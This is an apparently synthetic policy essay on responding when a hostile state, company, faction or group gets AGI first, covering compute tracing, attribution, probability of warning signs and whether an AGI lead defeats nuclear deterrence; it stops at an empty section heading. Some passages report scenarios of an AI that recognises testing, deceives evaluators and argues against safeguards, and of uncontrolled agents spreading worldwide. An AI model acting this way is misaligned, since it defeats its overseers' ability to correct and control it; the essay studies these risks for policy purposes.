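# Responding when a hostile party gets AGI first: pressure, sabotage, seizure and giving others equal capability

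## The situation and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable human experts. Companies in the United States and China are working towards it, and both governments regard advanced AI as a source of economic and military power. Much of the strategic writing on AGI is about how to stop a dangerous party from building it. It is harder to decide how to respond if that fails and a hostile state, company or group gets AGI first. The possible responses include sanctions, negotiation, sabotage, military attack, seizing the system and giving others an equally capable one.

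In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency tells its government that a laboratory in a rival country has for six weeks been running a system that does the work of expert programmers, chemists and military planners. The system runs on about 100,000 specialised chips in two data centres. Its operators are using part of it to search foreign power grids for security flaws and another part to design its successor. The agency is confident about the data centres, less confident about what the system can do, and split over what the rival government intends. The best laboratory at home expects to reach the same level in five months. Ministers can wait, bargain, cut off supplies, threaten or strike, but each option depends on some part of the report that may be wrong.

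### Terms

The holder is the party that controls AGI first and that others judge hostile. The responders are the governments, companies and organisations deciding how to respond.

Definitions of AGI set different thresholds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as the standard. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The useful threshold for responders is the level of a capable expert, because a system at that level can already do the thinking behind a hacking campaign or a weapons programme, even if it can't do other things. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Generality is separate from level of ability.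 Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow device, and describes the first large language models as general though barely articulate.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

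Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI. Unlike a model file, it cannot be copied onto a drive. A server with eight recent data-centre chips has enough memory to run a one-terabyte model. The laboratory in the scenario has the equivalent of 12,500 such servers, so it gets roughly 12,500 times as much work out of the same file. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend on both how capable a state's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

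A lead is how far the holder is ahead, measured in months of progress at the ordinary pace. A rough way to estimate it is to take the follower's best test score and count back to the day the leader first reached it. But calendar time can be a misleading measure once AI systems do the work of improving AI (automated AI research). Suppose the holder starts five months ahead, and its system then triples the pace of the holder's research for two months. The holder makes six months of progress while the responders make two, so the lead grows from five months to nine. An extreme lead could give the holder a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival or coalition could stop it from getting its way, though analysts dispute whether AGI would confer one.

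### Four kinds of holder

The scenario puts the system in the hands of a rival state. With a different owner, nearly every practical question changes.

A state already has its own army, police and power stations, but it needs time and a continuing supply of chips. Its leaders fear losing either, as well as retaliation, spies inside the laboratory and a war they might not win. No foreign court can order them to hand anything over, so responders have to rely on diplomacy, trade, the chip supply chain, covert operations and, in the extreme case, military force. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state that builds and controls a highly capable AI directly threatens the survival of its peers, and they don't make this conditional on the state's intentions.

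A company with AGI, or the few executives who control its systems, depends on others for electricity, chips, staff and investment, and on its host government to leave it alone. Its directors can go to prison, and its engineers can resign, leak or refuse to work. A regulator or court at home can close it down, but only if someone there knows what the company has, so secrecy is its best protection. Foreign governments are in a weaker position because they have to work through the host government. If the host decides to shield the company, they are in effect facing a rival state.

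A faction inside a government would be the hardest hostile party for outsiders to detect. It could be a security service, a military command or a leader's inner circle that takes over a system the state already owns. The faction needs passwords and obedience more than chips. Seizing a government has usually required thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, but a system that does expert work could reduce that number. The plotters would most fear being exposed while colleagues, auditors, judges or rival commanders can still revoke their access. Those people are also best placed to stop them. Sanctions or air strikes from abroad would harm the whole country, including everyone who might have resisted the faction.

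A criminal or terrorist group is very unlikely to train AGI itself. It would steal weights or download an open-weight model, then rent or hijack the compute to run it. Its members fear arrest and the loss of their servers, but they have no capital city to protect, and threats of punishment work badly on people who expect to stay anonymous or to die. Responders can act against them through police, cloud companies, chip sellers and payment firms, and can repair the weaknesses they would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would deter great powers but keep chips and weights away from "rogue actors", a category that includes small pariah states as well as terrorists.

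The word "first" doesn't quite fit such a group. If it stole the model, the victim still has the original, and if it uses an open-weight model, everyone else can use that model too. The danger is that the group attacks before defenders have started using the same capability.

### Hostile in whose judgement

Responders judge whether a holder is malicious from incomplete evidence about what the holder has done with the system so far, what its leaders have said, and how they behaved before they had it. That judgement can be wrong, and it can become outdated within a day if a coup, an election or a boardroom vote puts different people in control of the system.

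Hostility between great powers is likely to run both ways. Rendall and colleagues warn of a security dilemma between the United States and China, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe. They describe an American narrative that the two countries are already racing, citing a US commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In their assessment, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An official in Beijing who reads those American statements has some reason to see the United States as the hostile party.

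The literature on deterrence is also written from one side's point of view. Hendrycks and colleagues want a strategy under which "the broader Western world remains at the forefront". Any doctrine that allows an attack on a hostile holder's laboratory will therefore allow an attack on one's own once the other side adopts it.

### Before, after one, after several

Before a hostile party builds AGI, responders can hope to prevent it from doing so. A blocked chip shipment or a corrupted training run delays the project by months, during which no hostile party has AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues designed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for this period. They propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them.

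The same actions have a different effect once one party has the system. If the responders in the scenario had destroyed both data centres before training finished, the laboratory would have had no finished model. Six weeks later, a copy may be in a safe across the country, and nobody could be sure that a strike had destroyed the last one. A strike can still reduce how much work the system does. A holder that loses 90,000 of its 100,000 chips keeps an equally capable system but gets about a tenth of the work out of it, including a tenth of the searching for flaws and much slower automated research. Whether that reduction is enough depends on how much harm the remaining tenth can do. A single stolen design for a weapon might need very little compute to produce, while running a surveillance state or a large army of software agents would need a great deal.

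The holder can use its AGI to guard its networks, trace spies and plan retaliation, so an operation that looked easy a year earlier is now harder. Pressure such as cutting off chips may still keep the holder from running much of its AGI or training the next version, but it can no longer keep the holder from having AGI.

Once several parties have AGI, disabling one of them no longer removes the capability from the world. The outcome then depends on whether AGI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how quickly each side puts it to use. A hostile party whose rivals also have AGI is a more familiar problem, closer to an unfriendly state with a modern air force than to a power nobody can check. But each additional owner adds another place where the model weights can leak.

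Nobody outside the laboratory can tell clearly when one of these periods ends and the next begins. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government could therefore spend months planning to prevent a rival from building a system that the rival is already running.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

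That worry has some basis, because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they release. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a Chinese laboratory had made the same discovery and told its own government first, officials in Washington would probably have seen a threat.

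*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports a similar case from September. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, but it credited its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a more capable internal model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts from public releases and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap may be larger by an unknown amount. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four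 months, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. If that holds, a criminal group would wait about half a year to download a model that can hack as well as today's best commercial one.

People disagree about whether any of these systems is AGI. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman, when asked at a briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Toby Walsh of the University of New South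 Wales told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came years ago, with the first language models.

Tests have not settled the question. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, which gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, does not claim that Astra is AGI. The gap between the scores is a problem for intelligence agencies, which would have to judge a foreign system without knowing what software its owners were using with it.

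If Brockman is right, several parties already have AGI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with Astra at the top of Epoch's combined benchmark index, with a Google model close behind. All three models come from American companies, which will reassure some governments and alarm others. Debate has meanwhile moved on to superintelligence. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Responders would do better to ask whether a system has particular abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network or designing its own successor, than to argue over what to call it.

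### What responders can do

Responders have the following options, and they can combine them.

- They can investigate before acting, to establish who has the system, what it can do and how much power its lead gives.
- They can withhold chips, trade and services, and offer to restore them in return for limits on how the holder uses the system.
- They can threaten to sabotage the holder's AI projects if it crosses a line they have made known.
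- They can attack the data centres, with malicious software or with bombs.
- They can seize the system, or copy its weights and run them on their own compute.
- They can give well-intentioned parties AI as capable as the holder's, so that nobody has to face it with weaker tools.
- They can equip defenders ahead of everyone else, starting with the people who protect networks, hospitals and power grids.

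## Finding out who has the system and how sure to be before acting

The agency's report in the hypothetical case makes five claims, each of which depends on different evidence: the system exists, the rival state controls it, people there can still direct it, it does expert work, and its owners mean harm. Ministers can be nearly certain that the system exists, because a satellite has photographed the data centres, while still guessing whether its owners mean harm.

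### Does the system exist?

Most evidence of a secret AI project comes from tracing its chips. Manufacturers and distributors keep sales records, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Spending can be traced too. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that illicitly training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, would cost about $441 million. A private company in a market economy would struggle to hide purchases on that scale. A determined state might succeed, because it can evade any single method of detection.

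Public records can already identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Epoch found the buildings for only 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites, and a spy agency could find more. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to specific owners, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The laboratory in the scenario uses 100,000 chips, about 2% of those 4.5 million.

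Running chips also draw power and give off heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. Satellites can see the cooling equipment and transmission lines of a site that size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, below which a data centre starts to look like any other building. The amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, work that needs 130 megawatts today will need less than 10 in about five and a half years. A state could also keep a site off the grid by powering it with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. Or it could spread training over many small sites, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies as a growing problem for inspectors.

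It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a state has AGI when it doesn't. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of electricity to large AI data centres, so someone has to go inside a suspect building to be sure what it is, and a hostile state is unlikely to let them in. Even a building confirmed to be full of AI chips may be running ordinary chatbots. A laboratory's published models help a little because they show the minimum it can do. If it suddenly stops publishing, it may have made a breakthrough or run short of money.

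These detection methods work best before a hostile party has built AGI, because training takes a large cluster. Afterwards, evidence about its chips and power use can still show roughly how much AGI it can run at once, but can't rule out a hidden copy on a single server.

### Who controls it?

The first sign that a hostile party has AGI will sometimes be an attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn that AI could produce cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons that are very hard to trace, along with disinformation that points investigators at somebody else. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, where launch-detection satellites and forensic analysis mean that an attacker can't expect to stay anonymous.

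An accurate trace can still lead to the wrong party. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who used its Claude models to build targeting material on the US Navy. Schuler (2026) covers the case in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An investigator who had identified only the model would have traced the material to an American company instead of the Iran-linked actor.

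RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise to explore what officials would do in the middle of such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council and worked out advice for the president. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

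The first turn opened with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell the participants who was responsible. In all four runs they argued about the likeliest culprit, because their advice depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI agent that nobody controlled, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Participants also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would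 push them towards more aggressive action.

They did find some steps worth taking whoever was to blame. These included hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking control of factories, and nobody knew why. A president who had spent the first week confronting China would now have needed its help.

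By this point the participants wanted, but lacked, a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, trace its owner or tell an accident from an attack. Many noted that the people with those skills mostly work for private companies. The participants also doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down far more. They had no back channel to Beijing about runaway AI and no prepared plan. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks as well.

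Four short sessions about an invented crisis give some evidence of how strongly experienced people's advice depends on attribution, but they can't show which response would work. The exercise also gave participants a confirmed culprit after a week, which a real government might never get.

### Is a human still in control?

Even the operators of a system may not know whether they control it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) imagines a company whose new system can recognise when it is being tested. Its evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were planning to deceive them. The system earns the staff's trust with useful discoveries, then helps its allies in the company argue against colleagues who want stronger safeguards. Humans still sign the orders, but it is unclear whether they or the system are in charge. Some employees are worried but don't know whom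 in government to call. The paper recommends regular government interviews with AI company staff, a hotline answered by specialists, and inspectors based inside the companies. A government can set these up at home, but abroad it has to rely on spies, defectors and intercepted messages.

Outsiders can look at who is being harmed to judge whether the owner has lost control of its AI. An uncontrolled AI might damage its owner's networks along with everyone else's, although a ruthless government could accept some damage at home to disguise a deliberate attack. Intercepted messages between panicking engineers would be stronger evidence, if responders could be sure that nobody had staged them.

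Responders need to know who, if anyone, controls the system because threats designed for human opponents may do nothing to an AI that has escaped its owners. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence requires an adversary who perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes course to avoid punishment. Sanctions work on people who want to trade, and threats of bombing work on governments with cities to lose. A program that has copied itself onto servers in many countries has no territory to defend, and a strike on one data centre would leave the other copies running.

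Such a system might still bargain under threat if shutdown would frustrate its goals. But responders would have to know what it wanted, have some way to talk to it, and be able to reach enough of its copies to make the threat believable. The agents in RAND's second turn did not communicate, and participants asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology before deciding how to approach them.

Responders can isolate infected data centres, revoke stolen passwords and repair the flaws the AI is using, whether or not threats would deter it. Threatening the state that lost control of the AI is likely to backfire, because that government cannot order the attacks to stop and may hold the most useful material, such as a copy of the weights and records of where the system has been running. Threats make more sense before a government loses control, when they give it a reason to keep its AI contained.

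### What can it do?

Outside observers can usually see what a system achieved but not how much people helped. A sophisticated hack might be the work of AGI or of forty talented people with ordinary tools. A government that fears attack may also hide what its system can do until it has made copies, while one that wants concessions may exaggerate.

Inside access makes a large difference. The evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and no responder will get such data from a hostile laboratory. Even if an agency obtains a copy of the model, the model's scores may depend heavily on the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

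Responders can learn something about the rival's system by testing their own. Generous and colleagues argue that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover, so the only way to find out is to try it. In the scenario, the best domestic laboratory is five months behind, so the rival's model can do at least as much as the laboratory's current one. If the domestic model can already break into a copy of the national grid's control network, ministers should assume that the rival's can too.

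### What does the holder intend?

Intentions are hardest to observe. The rival's system is searching foreign power grids for security flaws, which could be preparation for sabotage, the kind of spying that governments already do, or a check on equipment that the rival uses at home. Malicious code left inside the grid would be much stronger evidence of a planned attack, while a private warning from the rival to the equipment's manufacturer would be evidence against one.

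Speeches are weak evidence because leaders boast to their voters and generals. Intercepted conversations used to be better evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. AI may also weaken the security of electronic communications, and officials who know that will avoid using them for sensitive discussions. The article concludes that human sources will matter more. They can report what officials say in person, but they may lie or repeat what their superiors want a foreign agency to hear.

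Defense One (2026) reported in August that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, had warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Bradley had also been "plagued" by AI hijinks among his own staff. A minister who hears a recording of a rival president ordering an attack now has to ask whether AI generated it, and may dismiss a real recording as fake.

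### A false report about a Chinese ship

An intelligence service can also mislead itself. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

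According to Schuler's summary, an analyst in Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look like any other. The military launched aircraft, and two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war." Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence.

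The sources are anonymous, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately comment. The reported events are still believable, partly because they did not require unusual carelessness. Schuler notes that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output. A recent article in Lawfare argues that agencies are placing AI at the point where information becomes judgement, and must therefore check that a model is doing the job they think it is.

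A mistaken report about a rival's AGI would be harder to correct than one about cargo. Officials could test a claim about cargo against the original intelligence, and a boarding party could have opened the containers. They would have nothing physical to inspect to check a claim about what a foreign model can do. A rival with AGI could also plant documents where it expected an analyst's chatbot to find them.

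### How much one warning is worth

An example with illustrative numbers shows how far a warning sign should change a government's mind. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has AGI, and that a warning sign, such as an unexplained cyberattack of exceptional skill, appears in 80% of cases where the rival has AGI and in 10% of cases where it doesn't.

Imagine 1,000 such situations. The rival has AGI in 50 of them, and the sign appears in 40 of those. It doesn't have AGI in the other 950, but the sign appears in 95 of those anyway. So the sign appears 135 times and is right 40 times:

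40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

After one fairly good warning, it is still more likely than not that the rival has no AGI, because cases without AGI were so much more common to begin with.

Now suppose a second sign appears, equally reliable and completely independent of the first. It turns up in 80% of the 40 true cases, which is 32, and in 10% of the 95 false ones, which is 9.5:

32 ÷ (32 + 9.5) ≈ 77%

The second step works only if the signs are independent, and real signs seldom are. If a cloud company builds an ordinary data centre, chip purchases, power use, heat and recruitment all rise together, and an analyst may count them as four separate signs even though they have one innocent cause. Two agencies may be relying on the same defector without knowing it. Analysts who have heard a first warning tend to let it shape how they read the next ambiguous report. Somebody who wants a war between two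 other countries could also fake several signs at once.

Suppose both signs come from the same chip broker, so that when the first is false, the second follows 70% of the time instead of 10%. When the first is true, the second follows 90% of the time. That leaves 36 true cases and 66.5 false ones, so the two signs together raise the chance to only 35%. Ministers who believed it was 77% would be badly wrong, even if every report they had was accurate.

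The starting estimate also matters. An official who began at 1% would reach only 39% after two independent signs, while one who began at 20% would reach 94%. They could end up arguing about the evidence when they actually disagree about how likely AGI was before they saw it. An agency that watches 20 laboratories with a 10% false-alarm rate for each should expect two alarms even if none of them has AGI.

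A party that has AGI can use it to hide the evidence. If that cuts the chance of the sign appearing when a party has AGI from 80% to 30%, seeing the sign raises the probability that the party has AGI from 5% to only about 14%. Not seeing it lowers the probability to about 4%, so the sign's absence is only weak evidence that the party lacks AGI.

### What to require before each step

The more harm a mistaken action would do, the surer responders should be before taking it. If an action does a certain amount of good when the suspicion is right and a certain amount of harm when it is wrong, it is worth taking only when

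probability > harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + good if right)

If an action would do nine times as much harm when wrong as good when right, it needs a probability above 90% that the hostile party has the system. If it would do nine times as much good as harm, anything above 10% is enough. An attack requires more certainty than a diplomatic query because a mistaken attack could start a war, while a mistaken query would cause some embarrassment.

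The probability has to cover every claim the action depends on. Suppose ministers are 80% sure that the system exists, and 80% sure of each of the other four claims if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%, even though an official could honestly describe each one as likely.

The percentages below are judgements, and a government that weighed the harms differently would choose others.

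| Action | What responders should have first | Confidence in the whole case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening their own networks | A plausible threat, from anyone | No minimum |
| Private diplomatic query | One credible sign, checked against its original source | About 10% |
| Withholding chips or services | Two kinds of evidence with different origins that the system exists, and a known owner | Above 50% |
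| Covert sabotage | The above, plus evidence of specific harmful plans and of who is directing the system | Above 80% |
| Armed attack | All five claims, a serious harm that is close, and good reason to think the attack would prevent it | Above 95% |

Responders should ask the rival government about its system early, because the answer is evidence. If that government seems to have lost control of the system, responders should offer help and ask it to shut the system down before they consider force. A shutdown with the owner's consent needs much less proof than force does, because a mistaken shutdown loses only a few days of computing. Attacks already under way justify isolating infected machines at home immediately, whoever is responsible, but they don't lower the standard of proof for striking another country.

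Before ordering sabotage or an attack, ministers should also have people who did not write the report review the raw evidence and try to find an innocent explanation. The reviewers should trace each sign back to its origin, count signs that share an origin as one, and mark every step where an AI system produced or summarised the material. In the spring of 2026, US officials went back to the underlying intelligence only after the aircraft had taken off.

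## Working out how much power an early lead gives

Suppose the second look at the evidence confirms the agency's report. The rival state has AGI, people in its government direct it, and the best laboratory at home is five months behind. Ministers need to know how much power that lead gives the rival. Even very dangerous responses start to look reasonable if it will give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, but they would be reckless if the lead will have closed by the summer.

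### How a lead could become decisive

People who expect an early lead to give a decisive advantage broadly argue that automated AI research would widen the lead, and that the holder would use the extra time to invent new weapons or build an economy that can outproduce all the others. With those weapons, it would defeat the nuclear arsenals that now stop one great power from conquering another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in a 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the book's fifth chapter, Bostrom argues that a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with potential competitors and establish a "singleton", a single power with no rival anywhere in the world. A lead of months matters in this version because progress is so fast. If a system goes from human level to far beyond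 it in a few weeks, a competitor three months behind is still at human level when the contest ends.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarians could use it to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. According to Goldstein and Salib's summary in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Aschenbrenner thinks AI would defeat nuclear arsenals by finding an adversary's weapons with better sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. If that worked, they write, the AI's owner would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex whatever it liked.

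In a scenario from an OpenAI paper on international security, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so a century of ordinary progress takes ten years. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would be obsolete before it first went to sea, because undersea sensing would already be fifty years past the point expected at the end of the submarine's working life.

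A lead might be decisive even without a sudden leap. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, noting that technological leads have let some nations overpower others. If a 30-year lead used to be enough, and AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, then a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. Kokotajlo was answering people who expect many projects to stay close together as advances spread through trade and theft, and coalitions to form against the leader. The argument fails if leaks speed up as much as technology does, and Kokotajlo later said that it contained a serious mistake.

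### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that any of this would let a party with AGI conquer a nuclear-armed state. His chapter appears in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and before 1945 it would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Today its arsenal makes it very hard to invade, although the United States has thousands more warheads. Its enemies' wealth hasn't given them much power to coerce it either. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He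 compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

The holder could escape this only by destroying its enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or by building a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

Nobody can test a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average two will survive, and the chance that none do is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the true figure is 95%, an average of ten will survive. AGI could run better simulations,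 but they would rest on assumptions that nobody could check before the real attack.

Decoys and random choices can defeat even very good intelligence analysis. A defender can add dummy launchers, and a general can choose a route by tossing a coin in a closed room. However capable the AI is, it can't predict the toss because it lacks the necessary information. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for such a strike may be beyond any computer.

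Governments already keep nuclear weapons largely separate from outside networks, and they could isolate their command systems more strictly. Some radio links have to remain, but officers can protect them with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Even a successful cyberattack would probably cut communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

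Finally, a state that feared a perfect missile shield could deliver warheads without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities or hiding them on the seabed near its ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon seems sceptical that AGI would detect every smuggled bomb.

Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive machines. The first ones contained no computers, and modern ones are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. AGI may improve sensors dramatically, but seawater still limits the distance at which they can pick up a submarine's engine noise. But Goldstein and Salib are less sure than Fearon and think Aschenbrenner could be right.

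Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, disagrees with Fearon more directly and argues that AI can make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale counts a strike as successful if the attacker avoids unacceptable damage in return, even if some weapons survive. In the example above, a strike that destroyed 95% of the warheads would leave ten. If missile defences stopped nine in ten of those, one would get through on average, and a sufficiently ruthless leader might accept that. A fairly good strike combined with fairly good defences is therefore more worrying than either alone. Fearon's best answer is that the leader would be relying on two untested percentages, and that the surviving bombs might arrive by boat rather than by missile.

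Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His case is strong if AGI is at the level of human experts, but weaker if it is far beyond that level.

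The power of an early lead also depends on timing. The countermeasures still work after a hostile party has AGI, but only if responders can deploy them faster than the holder can build the means to defeat them. Fearon expects the holder to face delays too, because even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, money, training and agreement among people who want different things. For example, adding decoys should usually be quicker than covering an ocean with sensors.

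The countermeasures are also dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to give more officers the authority to launch, or to install "dead hand" systems that fire automatically if the leadership is killed. Either would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A government may also strike first if it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail, as Miles Brundage warns in another chapter of the RAND collection. Such a mistake could start a war even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do.

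### Where nuclear weapons don't help

Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, but they would have to trust it to risk its own cities for them. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker defeat a country with neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally, by improving the attacker's targeting and disabling the defender's communications. He compares this with the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that once both sides have AGI, it would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under accurate fire.

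Nuclear powers have interests that they would not fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. A holder of AGI might therefore fight and win wars against its rivals' partners, as long as it did not invade the rivals themselves. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They think that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory but would lose the power to police the rest of the world.

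Fearon worries more about biological weapons than about conquest. If AGI let anybody design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, including the risk of retaliation and the difficulty of protecting their own people. A terrorist group may not care about either. So far, anyone who could design an agent has still had to make and spread it on a large scale, but a pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that obstacle.

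Influence campaigns are another way to harm a country without invading it. Fearon expects AGI to produce more distrust and division, but he calls it fanciful to think that AGI could quickly get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. Division would still weaken a country, because a government needs public cooperation to respond to an epidemic or a hostile power.

His argument also applies only weakly to a faction that uses AGI to take over its own government. A nuclear arsenal can't protect a country from the people who command the weapons, and a successful coup would give the faction control of them too.

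### What the United States got from its atomic monopoly

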